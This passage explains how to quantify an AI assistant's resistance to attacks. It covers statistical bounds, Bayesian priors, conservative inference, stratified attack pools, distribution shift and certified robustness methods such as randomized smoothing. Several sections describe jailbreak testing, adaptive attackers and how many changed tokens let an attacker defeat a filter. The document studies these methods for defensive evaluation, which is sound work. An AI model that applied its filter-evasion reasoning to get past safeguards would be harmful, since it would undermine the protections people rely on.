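Each failure multiplies the probability by the same fraction again, so the total testing time has to grow by roughly the length of the original test. The version for separate demands behaves the same way, with totals of 4,602, 9,229 and 13,855 demands for 0, 1 and 2 failures. Even if the only failure comes on the last demand of the first test, the second test must therefore be slightly longer than the first.

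These rules all assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. This assumption is pessimistic if the repair works, but Littlewood and Wright defended it because removing some faults barely lowers the failure rate. It is optimistic if the repair introduces a new fault, a possibility they had no model for. New faults are a serious concern for a language model, since training it to resist one attack may change how it responds to others. After retraining, a cautious company could require either a complete new test or the remainder of the test under the cumulative rule, whichever is longer. Both options need new attacks, because the developers have patched the system against the old ones.

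### Claims of one in a million

To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in a million succeeds, a company needs to test about three million attacks and see them all fail. At one attack per second, this takes five weeks. For one in a billion, it needs to test about three billion attacks, which takes 95 years at the same speed.

Mathematical proof can sometimes shorten the test. If a proof rules out failures on 99% of the inputs a program will receive, testers need to sample only from the remaining 1%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that this divides the number of test runs needed by 100. It is hard to see how to get such a proof for a language model's refusals, but one may be possible for a simple filter in front of the model.

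The classic arguments about such extreme claims come from aviation, where the usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. If a laboratory tested 10,000 copies at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

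Butler and Finelli then examined two ways of avoiding such long tests. The first is to extrapolate from a program's history of repairs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

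The second is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. However, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly takes as long as testing the whole system. An AI company also assumes independence if it multiplies the miss rates of an input filter and an output filter to get the miss rate of the pair.

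Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a lower requirement or stop trying to demonstrate such reliability by experiment. They still expected critical systems to use redundancy, but argued that no experiment could show whether redundancy or formal proof works better at these levels. Engineers would have to choose between them by extrapolation or by reasoning without experiments.

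Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar limit with a Bayesian argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees software run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. Giving even odds on a billion hours therefore requires having already seen a billion hours without failure.

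They also asked how far other evidence could fill the gap. For someone with no prior opinion of a development method that has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give only 92%. A proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining a good track record with a long clean test helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test must have held essentially that belief before the test.

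Littlewood and Strigini wanted to keep numerical requirements. They criticised aviation's certification guidelines for relying on good practice and documentation, which could not show that software met the very low failure rate expected of it. They recommended keeping safety functions simple and separate so they are easier to check, and designing the wider system so that no software needs to be so reliable. For an AI agent, this could mean limiting what it can do after a breach.

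In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier work and considered its message still valid, but denied having set a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The strongest claim that testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do. The two thought doubts about the test equipment and the judge had become more important because faster, cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible. If a judge never recognises one kind of breach, even three million attacks with no recorded breach give no information about that kind.

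## How does a prior belief change the credence?

About two thirds of the testing firm's certificates in the earlier example were false. A buyer who knew that 1% of the systems were strong, and that 74% of strong systems and 1.5% of weak ones pass, could have predicted this. Her credence that a certified system is strong would have been

(0.01 × 0.74) / (0.01 × 0.74 + 0.99 × 0.015) ≈ 0.33

This is Bayes' rule. The 1% is her *prior* probability and the 33% is her *posterior* probability. She had only two kinds of system to consider, but a real system's true attack success rate can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so its assessor needs a prior that covers the whole range.

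### Updating a belief about a rate

The usual choice is a Beta distribution, the same family of curves that gives the Clopper-Pearson bound. If p is the attack success rate, the height of the curve at p is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

where the assessor chooses the positive numbers a and b to match her belief. The average of the distribution is a/(a + b), and a larger total a + b means a narrower curve and a firmer opinion.

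Suppose x of n attacks are breaches. The probability of this result is proportional to pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability, and the exponents add up, so the posterior is another Beta distribution, Beta(a + x, b + n − x). Each breach adds one to a, and each resisted attack adds one to b. The credence in "at least 95% resistance" is the area under the posterior curve between p = 0 and p = 5%. In a spreadsheet, BETA.DIST(0.05, a + x, b + n − x, TRUE) gives this area.

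An assessor might start from Beta(1,1), the *uniform* prior, which treats every breach rate as equally likely. After the company's 5 breaches in 100 attacks, her posterior is Beta(6,96). The area under it up to a 5% breach rate is 0.39, so she has 39% credence that the assistant resists at least 95% of attacks, and thinks the claim is more likely false than true.

The confidence level for the same claim was 38%. The figures are close because the Clopper-Pearson bound uses Beta(6,95), which differs from her posterior by a single resisted attack. The totals that Littlewood and Wright calculated differed by one for the same reason, and they proved that the difference is always one test under a uniform prior. So 58 attacks without a breach are enough for 95% credence, compared with 59 for 95% confidence.

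This agreement justifies reading a confidence level as a credence only for someone who actually holds the uniform prior. That prior is a strange one to hold about a system that developers have trained to refuse, because it gives a 95% chance that more than 5% of attacks succeed and a 50% chance that more than half do.

### After a test with no breaches

The prior matters most when the test provides little information, typically because the test was short and found no breaches. Botts (2025), writing in the technical digest of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, notes that many modern systems never fail during testing, which makes it hard to quantify their probability of failure with classical statistics. Bayesian methods can bring in other evidence, such as computer simulations or expert opinion.

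Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) introduced formulas for this case in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*. (This is Keith Miller, not the Miller who wrote about error bars.) The formulas combine the results of random testing with prior assumptions about the probability of failure and information about the inputs the software will receive. The tester can adjust the estimate if the assumed mix of inputs changes. Miller and colleagues thought the method particularly suitable for reusable software and software on which lives depend.

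With a Beta(a, b) prior on the attack success rate, the expected rate after n failed attacks and no successes is a/(a + b + n). This is never zero, so a test with no successful attacks doesn't justify claiming perfect resistance. With a uniform prior, if all 59 attacks in a test fail, the expected success rate is 1.6% and the credence that the system resists at least 95% of attacks is 95%.

An engineer whose earlier products let through about a fifth of attacks might instead start from a Beta(2,8) prior, which has a mean of 20%. After the same 59 attacks, all blocked, her posterior is Beta(2,67) and her credence is only 86%. She needs 84 attacks, all blocked, to reach 95%.

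She ends up less convinced than someone with a uniform prior, who expected half of all attacks to succeed, even though she gave "at least 95% resistance" a slightly higher probability before the test (7% against 5%). Under either prior, 59 clean attacks practically rule out attack success rates above 10%, so the credence now depends mostly on how the prior weighted rates just below 5% against rates just above it. The uniform prior gives equal weight to the ranges 0–5% and 5–10%, while Beta(2,8) gives the second range about twice the weight of the first. Beta(2,8) is also what you get by starting from a uniform prior and then seeing one breach in eight imaginary attacks, and that breach lowers her credence more than the seven failed attacks raise it.

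### Where a prior comes from

Earlier systems are the most obvious source of a prior. A report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on components that rarely fail when called upon investigated how to estimate the prior from the failure records of many components. An AI company could use this method, called empirical Bayes, on earlier versions of its system. Suppose their true attack success rates, after allowing for chance in each test, seem to average 4% with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. The Beta distribution with that average and standard deviation is Beta(2,48).

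Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. The past products may be an unrepresentative sample by chance, or the new product may differ from them in some way that matters. For software, they knew of no convincing measure of similarity that could settle whether it does. The problem is at least as bad for language models. It seems reasonable to carry a prior over to an assistant with a new filter, but much less reasonable if the company has replaced the underlying model.

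Assessors can also use evidence about the design, or ask experts. *Quantifying parameters for Bayesian prior assumptions when estimating the probability of failure*, a follow-up to the work of Miller and his colleagues, is about how to obtain relevant information about a piece of software and combine it with the results of random testing. This is hard to do well. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that software engineering had a long history of very strong claims for particular development methods, usually with little evidence. In Bayesian terms, each claim was a prior with a high probability of success, and they did not think such priors could usually be justified.

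An assessor with no useful information still has to choose a prior, because more than one can express ignorance, as Bertolino and Strigini (1996) explain in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*. Someone might think a failure rate equally likely to lie between 10% and 20% or between 20% and 30%, which leads to the uniform prior. Someone else might think it equally likely to lie between 10% and 100%, 1% and 10%, or 0.1% and 1%, which leads to a very different prior, the *log-uniform*. Bertolino and Strigini found the second way of thinking closer to how people usually reason about software.

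The table gives the credence in "at least 95% resistance" for all four priors. The log-uniform prior here runs from 0.1% to 100%.

| Prior | Average attack success rate | Credence before testing | After 5 breaches in 100 | After no breaches in 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 5% | 39% | 95% |
| Beta(2,8) | 20% | 7% | 30% | 86% |
| Log-uniform | 14% | 57% | 56% | 99% |
| Beta(2,48) | 4% | 71% | 62% | 97% |

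Two assessors who both claim no prior knowledge therefore reach credences of 39% and 56% from the same 5 breaches. More data brings the credences closer. With 50 breaches in 1,000 attacks, the same observed rate, the four credences lie between about 43% and 55%.

### Choosing the prior to get the answer

A critic can object that the prior lets an assessor pick the result she wants. This is a serious problem when the assessor works for the developer. Suppose the company starts from Beta(2,198), a prior with an average breach rate of 1%. After 5 breaches in 100 attacks, it has 99% credence that the assistant resists at least 95% of attacks. The arithmetic is correct, but the prior has the weight of about 200 imaginary attacks, so it outweighs the 100 real ones.

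One defence is that the prior is at least visible. A reader who rejects Beta(2,198) can repeat the calculation with her own a and b in a minute. Littlewood and Strigini valued the Bayesian approach partly for this reason, since the usual alternative was to combine different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. However, she can only do this if she knows the test result as well as the posterior, so a company that reports a credence should also publish the number of attacks, the number of breaches and the prior.

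Test results can also count against a prior. Under a Beta(2,198) prior, the chance of 5 or more breaches in 100 attacks is only 1.7%. A company that sees that many breaches has good reason to doubt its prior, and shouldn't use it to explain the result away. This check works best if the company wrote down the prior and its pass rule before the test.

More data won't correct every bad prior. Bertolino and Strigini stress that anything with a prior probability of zero also has a posterior probability of zero. If an assessor is certain from the start that the attack success rate is below 5%, she will still be certain of it after 50 breaches in 100 attacks.

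A sceptical regulator still has to decide which prior to accept. She could demand the uniform prior, but as the table shows, it isn't the most cautious choice after a clean test. She could also ask the company to defend only the part of its prior that it has good evidence for.

### Stating only part of a prior

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor makes only one or two statements about the rate, such as "there is a 50% chance that the attack success rate is at most 1%". Many priors are consistent with such a statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior credence in the claim, and the assessor reports that credence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), which is mainly about dependent tests, describes this worst-case prior as containing the most conservative beliefs consistent with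 what the assessor has stated.

If the true breach rate is p, the probability of 59 attacks without a breach is (1 − p)⁵⁹, which falls as p rises. The 50% statement requires only that half of the prior probability lie at or below 1%. The worst-case prior for the claim "at most 5%" is the one that meets this requirement and gives the claim the lowest credence after the 59 attacks.

That half supports the claim wherever it lies. It supports the claim least if the clean test was as improbable as possible, so the opponent puts all of it at exactly 1%, where a clean test has a probability of 0.99⁵⁹, or 0.553. The other half can lie anywhere above 1%. The opponent wants it to count against the claim, so it must be above 5%, but it should also explain the clean test as well as possible. He therefore puts it a hair above 5%, where a clean test has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485. The lowest possible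 credence is

(0.5 × 0.553) / (0.5 × 0.553 + 0.5 × 0.0485) ≈ 0.92

So the assessor has at least 92% credence that the system resists at least 95% of attacks, whatever the rest of her prior is.

Suppose her 50% belief had only been that the rate is "at most 5%". The opponent now puts the first half at exactly 5% and the second half a hair above it. A clean test has practically the same probability in both places, so the two terms cancel:

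(0.5 × 0.0485) / (0.5 × 0.0485 + 0.5 × 0.0485) = 0.5

The guaranteed credence is still 50%, and would be even after a million clean attacks. No test can distinguish a rate of exactly 5% from one slightly higher, and the assessor hasn't ruled out that these are the only two possibilities. Testing can help only if she has some prior belief in a rate *clearly better* than the one she wants to claim.

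With a prior belief of strength w that the rate is at most 1%, the guaranteed credence in "at most 5%" after n clean attacks is

w × 0.99ⁿ / (w × 0.99ⁿ + (1 − w) × 0.95ⁿ)

Each clean attack multiplies the odds by at least 0.99/0.95, the same factor as in the betting test described earlier. A guaranteed credence of 95% therefore requires 72 clean attacks if w is 50%, 125 if it is 10%, and 19 if it is 90%. Lowering w from 50% to 10% less than doubles the number of attacks needed, so the method is fairly insensitive to the strength of the belief.

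### Worst cases depend on the claim

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve the problem for a different claim, a prediction that software will handle its next m demands without failure. Their assessor can divide the possible failure rates into any number of intervals and give a probability for each, and the test results can include failures. They prove that the worst-case prior puts all of each interval's probability at a single point, usually an endpoint, and that the unique solution to a set of equations determines where the points lie. Earlier explicit solutions were mostly limited to special cases.

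These priors treat only two or three failure rates as possible, which nobody believes. Salako and Muhammad say that the priors don't represent the assessor's beliefs, which are the probabilities she gave for the intervals. If she divides the range into ever finer intervals, the worst case approaches the result from an ordinary, complete prior.

They also emphasise that conservatism is "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior for one claim may be generous for another. Suppose the company has the same 50% belief in "at most 1%" and the same 59 clean attacks, but wants to predict that the next attack will fail. By their equations, the worst place for the doubtful half of the prior is now a rate of about 3.1%, and the probability that the next attack fails is guaranteed to be at least 98.5%. If the company used this prior for the original claim, it would have 100% credence that the rate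 is at most 5%, because the prior contains no rate above 3.1%. A company therefore has to find the worst-case prior separately for each claim.

Caution of this kind can require much more testing. Under a complete uniform prior, Littlewood and Wright's prediction for the next 46 demands required 4,602 demands without failure. Salako and Muhammad kept only three probabilities from that prior: that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in ten thousand, and above one in ten thousand. The worst prior consistent with these requires 46,861 demands without failure for the same prediction. If one demand fails, the total rises to 52,320, more than five times what the complete prior requires in that case.

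A breach can also reduce the guaranteed credence to zero. Suppose the assessor has stated only her 50% belief in "at most 1%", and a test of 1,000 attacks finds one breach. Her statement allows the rate to be exactly zero, so the opponent puts all of that 50% there. A rate of zero can't produce a breach, so the test eliminates that 50%, and the guaranteed credence in "at most 5%" falls to zero. Salako and Muhammad find the same result for their prediction when the assessor has specified only two intervals. They reject the complaint that this is too conservative, because the method can use only beliefs that the assessor has stated.

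She can avoid the collapse by adding that the system is probably not almost perfect. For example, she might give a 1% chance to breach rates up to 0.1%, 49% to rates between 0.1% and 1%, and 50% to everything higher. One breach in 93 attacks then gives her a guaranteed credence of 67% in "at most 5%", while the same result supports that claim with 95% confidence. After the company's 5 breaches in 100 attacks, her guaranteed credence is practically zero, because the opponent can put the 49% at a rate of 0.1%, where 5 breaches are almost impossible. Conservative inference is therefore mainly useful for tests with few or no breaches.

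### Might there be no weakness at all?

One kind of prior belief has an unusually strong effect. An assessor may think there is some chance that the failure rate is exactly zero because the software contains no faults. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this idea to explain how regulators can reasonably certify aircraft software. If f is the probability that the software is free of faults, and q is its probability of failing on each flight if it does have faults, the probability of n flights without a failure is

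f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first doesn't. If f is 99%, there is at least a 99% chance that the software never fails in the life of the fleet. A bound on the failure rate can't guarantee this, because a system that lets through one attack in a thousand will almost certainly be breached at least once in 10,000 attacks.

The formula also suggests how inspecting requirements and code helps certifiers, who don't expect to find faults at that stage and would be alarmed if they did. According to Rushby and colleagues, the inspections raise f. Flight tests then provide evidence about the second term, which covers the case where there are faults after all, and this calculation can also use a worst-case prior. There are too few test flights to justify a prediction for the fleet's whole life, but there may be enough for the first six months,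 when few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure then help to justify a prediction for the next six.

Rushby and colleagues proposed experiments to test whether realistic values of f would support this argument. One idea was to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given standard would ever fail because of certain faults. The theory fits certification practice well, but someone still has to justify the value of f.

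For the company's claim, a 50% belief that the rate is exactly zero, followed by 59 clean attacks, guarantees 95% credence in "at least 95% resistance". A 50% belief that the rate is at most 1% is much easier to defend and gives only slightly less credence, 92%. Bertolino and Strigini considered a real chance of perfection implausible for many kinds of software, though possible for simple programs developed under very strict quality criteria. A large language model is not a simple program, and because its output is usually partly random, even a prompt it has refused a hundred times may have a small chance of succeeding.

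The argument can't apply to the assistant as a whole once the judge has correctly recorded a breach. The probability that its attack success rate is zero is then zero, and no number of later failed attacks can raise it. If the company patches the assistant and argues that the new version might be perfect, Littlewood and Wright's objection to restarting the count after a repair still applies, so a high value of f would be hard to defend.

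Rushby and colleagues define fault-freeness more narrowly, though, as the absence of faults that could cause failures of the severity under consideration. An assistant that sometimes writes something rude may still be unable to transfer a customer's money if a small, separate program checks every payment and requires the customer's approval. The known breaches don't show that this program has a fault. Engineers could inspect it, perhaps prove parts of it correct, and give a reasonable value for f. That value would cover only unauthorised payments that have to pass through the program. The company would still need ordinary testing to estimate how often attacks succeed in other ways.

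## Which attacks does the 95% refer to?

The calculations so far relied on the assumptions that the company could draw attacks at random from its pool and that everyone agreed it was the right pool. Both assumptions are doubtful in practice. A resistance rate of 95% can be correct for one set of attacks and far too high for the attacks a system will face. The confidence level doesn't reflect this problem, because it only accounts for chance in which attacks are drawn from the pool.

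### What a test estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to write down the success criteria, goal distribution and attack conditions. Together, these define the true attack success rate, which is the probability that an attack built under those conditions, for a goal drawn at random from the distribution, gets a response that meets the criteria.

This rate can differ widely depending on the conditions, even when the goals and criteria stay the same. For example, attackers might tune their attacks on the company's own assistant, or tune them on another model and hope they work on the assistant too.

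Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates. One is *conceptual coherence*, which means that the comparison would make sense even if both true rates were known exactly. They criticise a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an older one, because the new method had 392 chances at each goal and the older one had only one. They also question comparisons between subjects, such as crime and adult content, because the prompts for one subject may be much harder to refuse, and the difference in rates may come from the prompts. Such a comparison does make sense if each subject's prompts appear in the same proportions as in real use.

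*Measurement validity* means that the observed rate is a good measurement of the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, ten for each of 16 categories taken from AI companies' usage policies. The study that introduced the set reported its highest success rates, over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for "political activities", which OpenAI explicitly banned. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political prompts with the policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly break the policy, complying with seven might, and complying with two would not. Many of the prompts asked whether the model *could* do something prohibited, rather than asking it to do so. A Llama 3 model responded to one about campaign materials with a request for more details, and seemed to treat the prompt as one about marketing.

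A larger sample of similar prompts would have given a narrower interval around the wrong quantity. In this case the mistake probably made the systems look less safe than they were. A developer testing its own system can easily make it look safer than it is by filling the pool with requests so crude that any model would refuse them.

### Benchmarks and red-team collections

A benchmark is rarely a random sample of real attacks. Benchmark designers usually write prompts to cover a list of topics, often with the same number for each, however common the topics are in real use. Red teamers look for attacks that work and keep the best ones, so their collections tend to contain a larger share of strong attacks than everyday misuse does. Public collections also go out of date once developers train their models to resist them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a benchmark that enters the training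 data for a system's next version without the testers' knowledge, so it can't show whether the new version is better. Logs of real attacks are closer to what the company needs, but they include only the attacks that somebody noticed.

If the company draws 100 prompts at random from a benchmark of 3,000, its lower bound applies to those 3,000 prompts. If it runs all of them, the only remaining randomness is in the model's responses, and the company knows the model's resistance on the benchmark quite precisely. To say anything about other attacks, the company has to argue that they resemble the benchmark. That argument depends on judgement, and a larger sample from the same benchmark doesn't strengthen it.

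Some recent methods for language models avoid this difficulty by defining a population from which a tester can draw at random. *Lumos* (2025) gives as an example the claim that the probability of a safe response is at least 0.99 over a stated distribution of prompts designed to elicit harm. The tester draws prompts independently from that distribution and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to five models. They paired ordinary requests with adversarial instructions, 100 to 200 for each request, and drew 300 pairs independently for each of three tasks, with every pair equally likely. Instead of sampling responses, their program bounded the chance of a violation by working through each model's possible responses to a prompt, starting with the most probable. In the privacy task, a prompt counted as risky if the model would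 reveal a leaked email address more than 10% of the time. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in that distribution were risky for each of the five models.

This is compatible with a resistance rate of 95%, because the share of prompts that are risky and the share of attacks that succeed are different quantities, even over the same population. If 42% of prompts succeed just over 10% of the time and the others never succeed, only about 4% of attacks succeed overall.

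Wadhwa and colleagues counted a prompt as not risky if their program couldn't determine whether it was. This is cautious when the aim is to show that a model is dangerous, but someone claiming that a model resists attacks would have to count such prompts as risky. The figures also hold only for the mixture of prompts used, so Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that anyone who adopts a model recalculate them for the prompts it will receive.

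### Weak and strong attacks

Suppose that 90% of the company's pool consists of weak attacks that succeed 1% of the time, and 10% consists of strong attacks that succeed 41% of the time. The overall attack success rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%

The assistant therefore resists 95% of attacks overall, but only 59% of strong ones. A report that gives only the first figure would badly mislead a bank that expects skilled attackers.

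A random draw of 100 attacks from this pool contains about 10 strong ones, of which about 4 succeed. If 4 of 10 succeed, the 95% lower bound on resistance to strong attacks is only 30%. The company can learn more by dividing the pool into *strata*, or groups of similar attacks, and testing each separately. If it tests 50 weak and 50 strong attacks and 20 of the strong ones succeed, the lower bound for strong attacks rises to about 47%.

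The equal split also improves the estimate of the overall rate, as long as the company still weights the two results by 90% and 10%. The standard error falls to 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a random draw of 100, because weak attacks nearly always fail and testing 90 of them is wasteful. But the Clopper-Pearson formula doesn't apply to a weighted total. A simple substitute is to calculate a 97.5% bound for each stratum and combine the two bounds with the same weights. If 20 of the 50 strong attacks succeed and none of the 50 weak ones do, this gives an overall lower bound of 88%. That is slightly worse than the 89.8% from 5 breaches in a random 100, because the substitute is so cautious that it cancels the gain in precision.

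Stratifying requires many more attacks when the company wants to make a strong claim about every stratum. To claim at least 95% resistance for each of ten strata, with 95% confidence in each claim, it needs to run 59 attacks per stratum, or 590 in total, and the system must resist them all. As with ten tries at a single test, the chance that at least one claim is wrong is then about 40%.

To be 95% confident that all ten bounds are correct, the company can use the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted risk by the number of bounds. Each stratum then has a risk of 0.5% and needs 104 clean attacks, or 1,040 in total. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies the correction to a choice between many versions of a filter, dividing the permitted risk by the number of versions before calculating an upper bound on the share of attacks that each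 one misses.

The company doesn't need the correction if it makes only one claim, that *every* stratum reaches 95%, and makes it only if all ten pass. If the true rate in some stratum is below 95%, that stratum has less than a 5% chance of passing, so the company has less than a 5% chance of making the false claim. But good systems will often fail. A system that resists 99% of attacks in every stratum has about a 0.3% chance of passing all ten 59-attack tests. Even with 153 attacks and up to 3 breaches allowed in each stratum, it passes all ten only about half the time.

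The company also has to define the strata before the test. If it calls attacks "strong" because they succeeded in that same test, the strong group will include some weak attacks that succeeded by chance, and the assistant's resistance to strong attacks will look lower than it is.

### When the mix changes

If the share of strong attacks doubles from 10% to 20% after the test, the assistant's resistance rate falls from 95% to 91%, although the assistant hasn't changed. A company that has measured each stratum separately can recalculate the overall rate for any mix. If it has only the overall rate, it can still work out how far that rate could fall.

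The calculation uses the *total variation distance* between the old and new populations, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each attack's share. In this example, the weak attacks lose 10 percentage points and the strong ones gain 10, so the distance is 10 points if the mix within each group stays the same. This means new attacks have replaced a tenth of the old population. At worst, all the replaced attacks would have failed and all their replacements succeed, so the resistance rate can fall by at most 10 points.

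| Share of strong attacks | Distance from the tested mix | Lowest rate the distance allows | Actual resistance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 points | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 10 points | 85% | 91% |
| 30% | 20 points | 75% | 87% |
| 50% | 40 points | 55% | 79% |
| 100% | 90 points | 5% | 59% |

The actual fall is always 40% of the distance because strong attacks succeed 40 percentage points more often than weak ones. The limit based on the distance alone is much lower because it allows for replacement attacks that always succeed.

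A company can leave a margin for such changes. If it expects the population to shift by no more than 3 points, it has to show at least 98% in the test for its 95% claim to remain true. For 95% confidence, this takes 149 attacks without a failure instead of 59. The 3 points are hard to justify because the test doesn't show how attackers will behave next year. The company's success may itself cause the shift, since attackers have little reason to keep using attacks that no longer work.

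New types of attack are harder to allow for, because the test provides no information about attacks that had no chance of being drawn. Suppose new types come to make up 5% of all attacks, while the old types keep their relative proportions. If the assistant resists 95% of the old attacks, the company can count on an overall rate of only 0.95 × 95%, or about 90%, because every new attack might succeed. The company could limit its claim to the types it tested, but customers have to deal with the new ones too.

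### Every setting of one attack

Dividing attacks into strata doesn't fully solve the problem of attackers who choose which attack to use. The 41% success rate of the strong attacks is itself an average, and a few of them may succeed nearly every time. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) both report that defences tested on fixed sets of attacks have generally done worse against attackers who adapt to them.

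In *PROSAC*, an earlier paper on image classifiers, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) wanted to claim with 95% confidence that an attack would cause a classifier to fail on at most 10% of images. A failure is an image that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. They fixed the type of attack and the largest change it could make to an image. They assumed that the attacker would choose well among the attack's other settings, such as the number of steps it takes.

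The procedure starts by assuming that the claim is false and at least one setting has a true failure rate above 10%. The tester runs the attack on the same 1,000 images at each setting and counts the failures. She then calculates a *p-value* from each count. This is a cautious estimate of how likely so few failures would be if the true rate were 10%. She keeps only the largest p-value, which belongs to the setting that caused the most failures. If that p-value is 5% or less, she rejects the assumption and certifies the classifier.

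By their formula, a classifier passes only if no setting causes more than 80 failures in 1,000 images. An exact binomial calculation would allow 84. The test needs no Bonferroni correction, however many settings there are, for the same reason as when all ten strata had to pass. If the claim is false, some setting has a true failure rate above 10%, and the classifier has at most a 5% chance of passing at that setting alone.

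Running every setting takes a long time, so Feng and colleagues used a search program that concentrates on the settings likely to have the largest p-values. To keep the guarantee, the tester has to lower the 5% threshold, because the search may miss the worst setting. In a trial with 100 combinations of settings, the search gave a more cautious result than running all 100, once it had run for enough rounds.

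Feng and colleagues certified nine classifiers separately against each of several attacks, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. Each certificate covers one type of attack and a fixed maximum change to the image. The attacker can't be allowed to choose that maximum, because no classifier can keep its failure rate low when images can be changed without limit. The procedure doesn't limit the chance that a safe classifier will fail certification, which Feng and colleagues accept as reasonable caution.

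### Attackers who react to the system

No comparable list of settings covers everything a person might type into a language model. Testers can instead define a population of attackers who react to what the model does. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) did this in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* for agents that choose software tools from a registry where outsiders can add misleading entries. Each trial has ten rounds. In each round, a language model writes new entries in response to the agent's previous choice, and the agent then chooses again.

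The Clopper-Pearson formula requires independent results, but the rounds depend on one another. Yeon and colleagues therefore count each ten-round trial as one result, and the agent succeeds only if it chooses a suitable tool in every round. The trials are independent because each starts over with a new request and new entries. After 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the agent's success rate was about 20% in the two hardest scenarios. The researchers expected that entries written without regard to the agent's choices would have given a bound close to its success rate in a clean registry.

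They reported upper bounds to show that the agents were fragile. A company claiming resistance would calculate a lower bound from the same kind of trial. The population would then be whole encounters with this particular attacker, and an attacker with more skill or more rounds could do better.

### Every small change to one input

Chen and colleagues point out that a model may have weaknesses that current attackers lack the time or information to find, so resistance measured with the best available attacks is only an upper bound on resistance in the worst case. A lower bound requires a proof that covers attacks nobody has tried.

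*Randomized smoothing* does this for small changes to an input. In Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's 2019 version for image classifiers, the classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and the method returns the most common label. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph get the label "stop sign". The Clopper-Pearson formula then gives a 95% lower bound of 98.3% on the probability that a new noisy copy gets this label.

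If an attacker changes the photograph slightly, most of the noisy copies that were likely before are still likely, so the share can fall only slightly. When the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the share stays above one half for every change smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(0.983) ≈ 2.1σ

where Φ⁻¹(0.983) is the number of standard deviations below which 98.3% of a bell curve lies. To measure the size of a change, one squares the change in each pixel value, adds the squares and takes the square root. With 95% confidence, no change below the limit can alter the winning label, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. The certificate applies only to this photograph, and gives no protection against larger changes.

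Bell-curve noise doesn't work for text, because there are no intermediate values between two words. Methods for language models randomly hide or replace words or characters instead. Suppose a filter looks at many copies of a prompt, each with about 90% of its words hidden at random, and blocks the prompt if most copies seem harmful. If an attacker replaces two words, both are hidden in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the copies, and his changes don't affect those copies. He can therefore lower the share that seems harmful by at most 19 percentage points. This is the earlier argument about total variation distance, applied to copies of a single prompt. If the lower bound on that share was 98% before his changes, he needs to replace at least seven words to have any chance of changing the verdict.

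In practice, filters often fail to detect a harmful request when most of its words are missing, so the lower bound is usually worse than this. Chen and colleagues calculated how many changed tokens (words or parts of words) such filters can tolerate. The average was 2.02 for a filter based on GPT-4o that replaces parts of the prompt at random. A filter based on Llama 3 8B reached 6.41 when the attacker could change only a set stretch of text added to the prompt. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who rephrases the whole request, because that changes many more tokens.

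A certificate can cover larger changes if it assumes something about the attack. *SmoothLLM* is a defence that randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its guarantee as the probability that at least half of N altered copies defeat the attack. If each copy does so with probability a, this is a sum of binomial probabilities, which comes to 99.4% for ten copies when a is 80%. But the value of a depends on the assumption that the attack always fails once k or more of its characters have changed.

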